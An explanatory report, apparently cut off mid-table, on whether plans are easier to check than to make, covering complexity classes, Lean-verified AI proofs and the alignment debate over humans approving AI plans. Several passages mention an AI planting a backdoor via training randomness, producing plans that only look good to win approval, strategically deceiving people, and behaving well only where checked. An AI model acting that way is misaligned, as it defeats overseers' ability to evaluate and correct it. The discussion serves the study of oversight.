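# Can plans for the real world be checked more easily than they can be made?

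## What it means for checking to be easier than finding

A verification-generation gap is a difference in effort between checking a proposed solution to a problem and finding one. Factoring large numbers is the standard example. No published method lets an existing computer find the factors of a typical 600-digit product of two primes, but a phone can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number in well under a second. Computer scientists have studied such gaps since the 1970s, and much of cryptography depends on them.

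The idea now also applies to AI systems, which draft plans as well as puzzle answers. Some of them may come to plan better than the people who have to approve their plans. If checking is easier than finding, those people keep some control, because they can reject a bad plan even when they could not have written a good one. Cook (2024) similarly argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI model is commercially acceptable where verifying its answers costs far less than producing them. In this report, the planner is the person or system that produces a plan, and the checker is the person or system that decides whether to accept it. Checking means deciding whether a given plan meets a stated requirement.

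### Counting the steps

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells. If the setter fills in 30 of them as clues, there are 9^51 ways to fill the other 51 with digits, or about 5 × 10^48. To check a finished grid, a person confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds every digit from 1 to 9. That means looking at a cell 243 times, plus 30 more to confirm that the clues are unchanged.

The number of candidates exaggerates how hard a Sudoku is, because each clue rules out many fillings at once and a solver doesn't need to try them all. Logical formulas show more clearly how the number of candidates grows. Take three statements, a, b and c, each either true or false, and three conditions: "a or b", "not a or c", "not b or not c". There are eight possible assignments, and two of them meet all three conditions. Finding such an assignment is called the satisfiability problem. With 100 statements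 and 400 conditions that each involve three statements, there are about 10^30 assignments, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one assignment takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Each further statement doubles the number of candidates but adds only a few look-ups to the check.

Clever solvers are far faster than trying every possibility for many formulas, but nobody has a method that is fast for all of them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known algorithm is much faster than going through all the groups of 300, but checking a given list of names means looking at only 44,850 pairs.

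### Where the gap comes from

Complexity theory makes this exact for yes/no questions. Let n be the length of the input, for instance the number of symbols needed to write the formula down. A question belongs to the class P if some algorithm always answers it correctly in at most about n^k steps, for some fixed k. (Computer scientists call this polynomial time and treat it as a rough stand-in for "fast".)

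A question belongs to NP if its "yes" answers have certificates. A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that lets a checker confirm it quickly. More exactly, there has to be a polynomial-time checking procedure V that takes an input x and a certificate c, such that:

- if the true answer for x is yes, at least one c of polynomial length makes V accept;
- if the true answer is no, V rejects every c.

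For "does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" the certificate is the assignment. For the Facebook question it is the list of 300 names.

The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP. One example is "Is it true that no assignment satisfies this formula?", because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", no known kind of evidence is always short, and most researchers doubt that one exists. It can therefore be much harder to check a claim that no solution exists than a claim that one does. Requirements on plans can resemble either kind of claim. "There is a way to deliver all the parcels by noon" is like a claim that a solution exists, and "nothing in this plan can cause a blackout" is like a claim that none does.

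So checking is easier than finding because the checker is given a certificate. If the checker is told only that a formula is satisfiable, the whole original problem remains to be solved. This is easy to overlook with puzzles, because the answer is its own certificate. A plan for the real world is not necessarily a certificate that the plan will work. Some planning questions are in classes believed to be harder than NP, and for these a correct "yes" may have no short certificate.

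Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can answer the question directly can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is true, meaning that a machine can quickly find the answer to every question whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists think it isn't, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof either way.

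AI systems settled a lot of mathematics close to the P versus NP problem during the autumn. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, about circuits that only add and multiply. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Two days later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". On 3 December, with those results already public, Fortnow wrote that he still expects no proof within a lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that.

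Resolving the P versus NP question would probably be less useful to someone judging a plan than the question's fame suggests. P and NP describe how effort grows, in the worst case, as problems get larger. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing solvers cope well with the problems people care about.

### Proofs that a machine can check

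The gap between checking and finding is widest in recent AI mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that software has to do it. One such program is the proof assistant Lean. The author writes the argument in Lean's language, and a small trusted component called the kernel accepts or rejects it. The proof serves as the certificate, and the kernel can check it without any information about how it was found.

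On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the primes. He had worked on it with the AI model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release had no paper, only about 17 million lines of source code. The formal statement of the result is two lines long. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists how long the checks took. A checker called con-leche accepted the whole exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and a separately written checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

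OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, released four days later, is a similar case. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power ω such that some method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^ω arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method gives 3, decades of work had lowered that to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Half of that result is that no possible algorithm does better, and a claim about every possible algorithm need not have a short certificate. This one has a certificate of 111 pages. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found that the Lean file stating the theorem is short and readable. The file lists the operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, and defines the exponent. A person can read that file and leave checking the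 proof to the computer.

The kernel cannot check whether the Lean statement matches the written theorem, though, and reading it to find out takes work. The Lean version of the 9/4 theorem leaves out division, which the written version allows. Maier judges that this matters little here, since a 1973 result by Strassen implies that allowing division doesn't lower the exponent when the matrix entries come from an infinite field. Other mismatches are larger. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. The Xena project, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warned in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, the project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main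 theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the paper's main theorem had been checked, even though the check itself was sound.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library did this work in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel and its rivals during 2026, once AI models had become good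 at finding them. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

### Tasks without a kernel

Few tasks come with anything like the proof checker Lean. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with how much they take to do.

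Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei's examples are Sudoku, crosswords and the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can try out the site in minutes. Wei's announcement of the essay adds questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, whose answers may require searching a hundred websites to find but are simple to confirm. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing some data-processing scripts, take about as long to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Confirming every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that someone thought of in an afternoon may take years to test.

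The Instagram example is the weakest of these. Wei counts trying out the site as verifying it, but this checks only what a visitor can see, such as whether photographs load. It doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords or can handle ten times the traffic, and the engineers spent a good part of their years of work on such things.

Wei also notes that preparation can move a task from one group to another. An answer key turns the marking of a competition problem into a comparison, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for code. From this comes "verifier's law": how easy it is to train an AI system on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, so AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions for "easy to verify":

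- people agree on what a good answer is;
- checking one answer takes seconds;
- a checker can handle many answers at once;
- the verdict follows the real quality closely;
- the verdict ranks answers by quality and does not just pass or fail them.

The "law" is a rule of thumb, and Wei's proportionality has no units. But it fits the way developers train current models, by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. The past months' results in mathematics are also about what we would expect from it. If the law is roughly right, a planner improves fastest at whatever its trainers could score, which should concern anyone hoping to approve AI plans. A ten-year plan for a river basin fails nearly all five conditions, so its planner has probably learned from some substitute, such as whether human readers liked the plan.

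### Three meanings of "easier"

"Easier" has meant different things in these examples. It can mean that checking takes fewer computing steps, which is the sense used for P and NP, that it takes less human time, or that it requires less ability, so that someone who could never have found the answer can still tell whether it is right.

The three often go together, as in Sudoku, where a child can check the hardest grid in the newspaper, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that people had so far understood almost none of the new proofs. Aaronson also quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, calling the paper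 impossible to read without AI help. The models had spent three hours on the average result, according to OpenAI figures cited by Friedman (2026) in *Human skepticism and formal verification*. People therefore take much longer to check some of these papers than the models took to find the proofs.

By contrast, a proof from the same autumn about Landau–Siegel zeros, a notorious obstacle in number theory, was quick to check. OpenAI's version ran to eight pages, and mathematicians soon cut it to five. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) estimates that an expert could read the proof in a few hours, though nobody had found the argument in decades. Checking it therefore takes far less time than finding it, but the saving in ability is much smaller because the reader still has to be an expert. Fact-checking an essay, on the other hand, may take longer than writing one but be possible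 for people who write badly.

When the planner is more capable than the checker, the sense of "easier" that matters most is requiring less ability. An approving body that is short of time can hire more readers, and one that is short of computing power can rent it, but neither helps if no available reader can tell whether the crucial step is sound. Lean gets around this by breaking a deep argument into steps so small that checking them takes no mathematical talent. As Friedman says, believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and the believer may have no idea why it is true. That might be good enough for approving a plan, but breaking up an argument this way requires an exact statement of the goal and a fixed set of rules, and most plans have neither.

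### Plans with open-ended consequences

A plan has open-ended consequences when its effects can't all be listed in advance and have no natural end date. A plan to dam a river for electricity is an example. The engineers can state the output they want and the load the wall must bear, but the dam will also change the fishing downstream, the silt that reaches the delta, the livelihoods of the people who have to move, and relations with the country across the border. These effects have no set end date. A delivery route through twenty towns with known distances does not have open-ended consequences if the only requirement is that the route be short.

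| | Puzzle | Formal proof | Program | Plan with open-ended consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a full statement of the requirement? | Yes, the rules | Yes, though a person must confirm that it means what was intended | In part; tests and specifications cover some of what users want | In part; nobody can list every effect that would matter |
| Does the checker have all the facts? | Yes | Yes, the axioms and definitions | The code, but not everything about its users, its attackers and the machines it runs on | No; the outcome depends on events and choices still to come |
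| Can someone repeat the check? | Yes | Yes, with different checkers | Usually, in a test environment | A reading or a simulation, yes; the real outcome happens once |
| Can someone undo an error? | Yes, with an eraser | Yes, by withdrawing the proof | Often, with a patch, though leaked data stays leaked | Sometimes; some effects are permanent |

Programs sit between the two ends. We can inspect their code and run their tests as often as we like, but no general method can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. The problem in the first row already appears with proofs, as the 38 mismatched theorems show. An expert can correct it there by reading one short file, but no such file exists for the dam.

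Most real plans mix parts that are quick to check with parts that aren't. Checking whether the dam's budget adds up, or whether two crews need the same crane in the same week, is nearly as quick as checking a Sudoku. For the rest, a planner can attach forecasts, models and precedents, which can partly serve as a certificate, but only for a checker who already has reason to trust them. A kernel can confirm that a forecast follows from its assumptions, but not that the delta will still have enough silt in 2060. That depends on rainfall and on other people's dams, and the planner can't supply those facts with the plan because they don't exist yet.

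## The dispute over plans that people could not have made themselves

Whoever approves the dam therefore has to rely partly on trust. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over a harder case, in which the planner also understands rivers, markets and governments better than the checker does. They disagree about whether the checker can still tell a good plan from a bad one. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe assume the checker can, because they have AI systems do most of the thinking while people approve the results.

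### Reviewing takes fewer hours than writing

The case that checking is easier comes mostly from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. People compare smartphones that they could never build. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and Leike reasons that promotions and dismissals would be close to random if they couldn't do this. Spectators can usually tell who is winning a match between players far better than themselves. Nutritional supplements are harder to evaluate, because buyers have no laboratory and can only take the pills and see how they feel. The market is full of supplements that don't do what the label promises.

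Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once gave the same papers to two separate committees. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each). The committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. For papers that reviewers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, he reports 94% agreement on acceptance.

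Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). The reviewers did clearly better, so 12 hours of reading does yield some information. But agreement doesn't show that either committee was right, since both may make the same mistakes. Leike claims only that the result holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which may differ from advancing science.

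NeurIPS reviewers write such papers themselves. They saved time, but the experiment didn't test whether people who could not have written the papers could judge them.

Even the saving in time depends on authors being slow. OpenAI's models took about three hours per result to produce its 722 October papers. At 12 hours per paper, reviewing them all would take one person nearly five working years. Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering, describes the same problem with code, where human review worked because authors and reviewers had a similar pace until AI coding assistants sped up the authors. He concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to do the reviewing as well. That would address the shortage of hours, but someone would then have to decide whether to trust the AI reviewer.

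Leike lists exceptions of his own. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to check than honest work. Leike's example is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can exploit later. A malicious AI could plant one in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

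The most important exception for plans is work that must be reviewed before anyone may run it. If code might contain a trojan, the reviewer can't run it to check, and Leike suspects that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. A plan for a river basin presents the same problem, except for any parts people can test separately, because reviewers must approve the plan before it is carried out. Leike wasn't claiming that such plans are easier to check than to make. He wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate, and he counted it an advantage that nobody would have to use long-term real-world outcomes to supervise this work.

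### Plans that work for reasons the checker doesn't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people could not check the plans that would matter most. His argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022) concerns what he calls pivotal acts, single acts large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. It runs roughly as follows:

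1. A decisive plan is one that people can't already find and carry out for themselves. Otherwise they wouldn't need the AI.
2. Such a plan works because the planner has figured out things about the world that the checkers don't know.
3. The plan's effects pass through that same world, which the checkers only partly understand.
4. To tell from a plan whether its effects will be good, checkers must be able to work out those effects from their own knowledge.
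5. Therefore, checkers can't tell from a decisive plan whether its effects will be good.

Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both decisive and checkable by humans. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell why the air would come out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

The illustration shows that reading a design may not be enough to check it, but there are other ways. Given a working machine, a thirteenth-century buyer could switch it on and feel the air. A patient inventor could also teach the missing physics one claim at a time, letting the buyer feel that a gas warms when compressed and cools as it expands. So a checker's initial knowledge may not limit what they can eventually confirm.

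The buyer can't confirm this way that nothing else will happen. Manufacturers filled air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists worked out, in 1974, that these gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The machines had passed every test of whether they cooled the room. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for effects like this, which nobody thought to test for, and for plans that get only one try. He expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from it.

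### The record of research and development

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and says that verification is much easier than generation in practically every area of research and development. This amounts to rejecting premise 4. Checkers don't have to derive a plan's effects from what they already know, just as physicists could test general relativity without having invented it.

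Christiano also doubts that anyone needs a decisive plan. Well-behaved AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger. People could check each of these separately.

When a reader asked for examples of easy checking, Christiano gave these:

- papers in theoretical computer science, where even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea;
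- papers in machine learning, given independent replications or a look at the code;
- software, if the checker can use it and also gets clear explanations and good tests;
- theories in physics, which have to account for what people have already observed;
- graphics processors and quantum computers, if the checker can run experiments on them;
- philosophy, futurism and ideas about alignment, where he admits that there is less objective evidence.

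Four of the six rely on someone having tried the thing out or collected data. Christiano is almost certain that checking a hardware design before anyone builds it is also easier than producing it, but he has less experience with that. Theoretical computer science doesn't need trials because it has proofs. Philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas have neither, and they most resemble a twenty-year plan for a river.

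Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand by experimenting with weaker systems and deliberately producing failures. He concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. For some of the highest-level questions, people will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. This limits his own argument, because the good record of research and development is weaker evidence about decisions of that kind.

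### Sending back whatever is unclear

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He points out that the intuition behind it comes from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

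This argument compares the easiest program to write with the hardest program to check. The first commenter to reply used the analogy of ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to approve. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a halting program and receives one whose behaviour is unclear can send it back.

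Other commenters wanted the producer to supply a proof along with the answer. For example, a checker given only a 600-digit number has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but a producer who multiplied two primes to get it can supply them as proof. If a proof is too hard to follow, the checker can reject it.

Both rules lose some good plans. If the best way to protect the delta relies on a subtle effect that nobody can explain to the approving body, the delta will get a plainer and perhaps worse plan. That loss may be acceptable. A more serious problem is that the checker can only send back what looks unclear. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It looked clear, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

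A planner rewarded for approval during training may produce plans with such flaws even if it doesn't aim to deceive. Plans that only look good may also far outnumber good ones, because a good plan has to be good as well as look good. But the same is true of human proposals, and people who try to write good ones often succeed. So we can't conclude much from the count until we know what the planner is searching for.

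Commenters on Wentworth's post then discussed how many errors a checker can acceptably miss. One participant argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The first commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

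That seems right for work that arrives in many pieces. If each attempt at fraud has an independent one-in-ten chance of being detected, someone who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once. With a single irreversible plan, the chance stays at one in ten. An AI critic could raise it by pointing to specific flaws, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. But a critic that reports no flaws hasn't shown that there are none. As another commenter noted, the claim "this plan contains no hidden dangerous message" resembles the claims in co-NP.

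### Problems without a written test

A checker who asks for a proof has to know what it should prove. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth argues that for most real problems nobody can write this down. His example is a shopper who wants the refrigerator that best fits their long-term values but doesn't understand those values well enough to turn them into a test. If an AI supplied a formal proof that one refrigerator was the best, the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

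Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether a particular piece of work was good. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each contribute to an expensive product that works only if everyone does their part correctly. When the product fails at launch, the worker who built the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector was good, and finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself.

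Wentworth describes such problems as lying outside NP. A commenter objected that NP is a class of exactly stated computational problems, and that choosing a refrigerator isn't one of them. The objection seems correct, so complexity theory can't settle the argument. If anything, this strengthens Wentworth's practical point, because more computing power can help with a hard problem that is exactly stated, but it doesn't help a checker who can't say what to compute. The people approving the dam can ask for a proof that the wall will bear its load, but before asking for a proof that the dam will be good for the region, they have to agree on what that means.

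In the post, Wentworth looks around the house at a keyboard, a desk, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and predicts that close research into most of them would reveal faults that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the faults. In the comments he adds the example of someone who adjusts to a badly placed screen without noticing the awkward angle, and later has trouble working out why their neck hurts. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to receive work with the same kind of hidden fault.

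Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth's examples show at most that checking isn't easy, while Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than making. A refrigerator with hidden faults would be a counterexample only if building a better one from scratch took less effort than noticing the faults. Another commenter gave the example of a pepper grinder, which anyone can test but few people could make.

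Shah's reply answers the household examples, but it is less useful to someone approving an AI's plan, who needs checking to be feasible as well as easier than planning. Suppose that finding a certain plan takes ten times the ability of the best human expert and checking it takes five times. Checking is then much easier than finding, but no human expert could do it. Wentworth similarly argues that delegation is unsafe if even one property is both essential to safety and hard to check, such as whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people. A commenter noted in response that strategic deception covers many features, some of which people can check for. Such partial checks provide evidence, but how much depends on whether the features people can detect tend to accompany the ones they can't.

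### Experiments, formal methods or neither

People disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how others can check it. His first category is work with a clear numerical score, such as how well a model predicts text. Physics and biology usually lack a single score but have experiments, and mathematics has formal methods, including proofs that people check by hand. Philosophy, futurism and some political debates have none of these, so people think about the work, argue about it and come to a view.

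Carlsmith calls this last kind "conceptual research", meaning work that can't be tested at the time someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count, because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A forecast does count, because people have to decide before events show whether it was right. The long-run part of the dam plan also counts. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, since they still disagree about it so much.

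Most of Leike's and Christiano's examples can be checked with a score, an experiment or a proof. Yudkowsky is thinking of plans that can't be checked in any of these ways by the time people must decide. Both sides could therefore be right about their own cases, and how far each view applies to a real plan depends on how much of the plan can be checked in time.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can use the kinds of research they can check to get better at judging the rest. One possible experiment would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. This would directly test whether people can judge work that is beyond them, which the NeurIPS figures leave open. Success in string theory might not carry over to plans for river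 basins, but repeated failure would be a reason to doubt that approving bodies in other fields can judge plans they could not have made.

A checker can also examine where a plan came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader can judge by its claims or by its authors' reputation and the peer review. For an AI planner, the second way would mean studying how it behaves on problems that people can check and how well that behaviour carries over to harder ones. This fails if the AI deliberately behaves well only where people can check. Carlsmith also describes a murder suspect with a detailed and consistent alibi. The investigator believes the story partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, but a superintelligence could have.

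### Separating planning from approval

Some designs for advanced AI work only if people can judge plans they didn't make. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler (2023) proposes that some AI systems generate many plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in small steps with budgets and schedules. A poorly explained plan should probably be rejected, but if people can't judge the plans that survive criticism, the AI critics effectively make the decision. David Dalrymple proposed a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which his later programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely replaced. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, had already objected to Drexler's earlier idea of splitting AI into separate services. Soares argued that either the pieces are too limited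 to matter or one of them is capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. The second possibility is the relevant one for Drexler's later model, which allows arbitrarily capable systems in any role. Dalrymple answered that the highly capable part of his own design would do engineering, and that formal specifications and automatic checks against them would direct it at the right objective. That requires someone to write the objective down exactly, which Wentworth's refrigerator buyer couldn't do.

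## Working out how hard a plan is to check

Suppose we have an exact statement of a plan's objective and a model of the part of the world where the plan will operate. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, have worked out how hard it then is to check the plan. They call this check plan evaluation, which means computing how likely a given plan is to reach its goal in a given model. The matching search problem is plan existence, which means deciding whether any plan within a stated size is likely enough to reach the goal. The verification-generation gap for plans is the difference in difficulty between these two problems.

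### Plans with no uncertainty

In classical planning, the simplest case, a model consists of facts that are either true or false, a list of the facts that are true at the start, and a set of actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, gives a plan with six actions: go to work, write a report, go to the grocery store, buy food, go home and make dinner. A checker starts with the initial facts and goes through the actions in order. Buying food, for example, requires being at the store, which the previous action made true. The plan works if every action's preconditions hold when the checker reaches it and dinner is ready at the end. Checking a plan with 1,000 actions that each involve 20 facts takes about 20,000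 look-ups.

Finding such a plan is harder. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) notes that evaluating a given plan takes polynomial time, while deciding whether a plan of modest length exists is NP-complete. (A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates quickly into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.) A classical plan, like a Sudoku solution, therefore needs no separate proof that it works. Planning programs often do better than NP-completeness suggests. Rintanen points out that plans for real problems are often short, that there are good rules of thumb for guessing them, and that some plan is usually trivial to find if resources are unlimited.

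Stepping through a plan is quick only if the plan is reasonably short. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a binary counter with n digits, all 0 at the start. The only action adds one, and the goal is to make every digit 1. The shortest plan has 2^n − 1 steps. With 50 digits that is more than 10^15 steps, though the problem can be described in half a page. Each step is trivial to check, but a computer that checked a billion a second would need 13 days, and each extra digit doubles the time. When plans may be this long, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the question) and unlimited time.

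Stepping through a plan also doesn't show whether it follows a required procedure. Suppose many crews are working on the dam, each with its own fixed sequence of pours and inspections, and the master schedule lists only "pour, pour, inspect, pour" and so on. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) proves that checking whether this kind of schedule respects every crew's sequence is NP-complete, even when the actions have no preconditions or effects. But the planner can provide a certificate with almost no extra work by writing the crew's name beside each entry, and anyone can then check the schedule in one pass.

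### Plans that must work from every possible start

Often nobody knows exactly what situation a plan will start in. Conformant planning deals with cases where the plan can't include a step to find out. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that works as a classical plan from every possible initial state.

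Suppose the operator of a flooded pumping station has to close 30 valves without knowing which are open. There are 2^30 possible starts, about a billion. If each valve responds only to its own signal, the plan "send all 30 close signals" is easy to check, because if it works with all the valves open and with all of them closed, it works from every start. But if valve 7 jams whenever valve 2 is open and valve 5 is closed, the plan fails from a quarter of the starts at which valve 7 is open, and testing those two starts doesn't reveal the failure.

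Eiter and colleagues found that checking whether a plan works from every possible start is co-NP-complete in general. This holds even if the plan has a small fixed number of steps, takes one action at a time, and uses only actions whose results are certain. A single start from which the plan fails is enough to prove that it doesn't always work, but there may be no short proof that a plan does.

A one-step plan shows why. Suppose a logical formula contains 100 statements, and we don't know at the start which of them are true. The plan's goal is to open a gate, and its only action opens the gate unless the formula is true. The plan works from every possible start exactly when no combination of true and false statements satisfies the formula. Anyone who could quickly check all one-step plans of this kind could therefore quickly solve the satisfiability problem.

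How much harder it is to find a conformant plan than to check one depends on how long the plan may be. With 50 possible actions and only three steps, there are 125,000 candidates. The planner can try them all, and it spends nearly all its effort checking them. Eiter and colleagues put finding a plan with a fixed number of steps, and one action per step, in a class only slightly above co-NP. If the plan can be any length, finding one is provably beyond any polynomial-time method. The planner has to keep track of every set of states that the world might be in, and Rintanen (2004) notes in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that n facts give 2^n states but 2^(2^n) such sets. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. A checker only has to follow the sets that the given plan passes through, one per step, but a single set may still contain a billion valve positions.

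Many problems are more like the valves that don't interact. Palacios and Geffner showed that most of the field's standard test problems have a fairly small list of "critical" starts, and any plan that works from all of those works from every other start too. The effort grows exponentially only with the number of uncertain conditions that have to be considered together, which they call the conformant width. Their planner used this to win the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. A planner could supply such a list with the plan, and the checker would then need to confirm from the model that nothing outside the list interacts. Their method assumes that all the uncertainty is about the start, though they also tried an extension to actions with uncertain results.

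### Plans that are only likely to work

Most real plans can't guarantee success, so their checkers ask whether the chance of success is high enough. Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a sand castle. There are two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, which together make four states. At the start there is neither, and the goal is to have a castle. There are two actions:

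- Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing.
- Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat, which holds back the waves, and with probability 1/4 if there isn't. If building fails when there is a moat, the moat collapses half the time.

Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". To evaluate it, the checker works out the probability of each state after each step:

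| | Neither | Moat only | Castle only | Moat and castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
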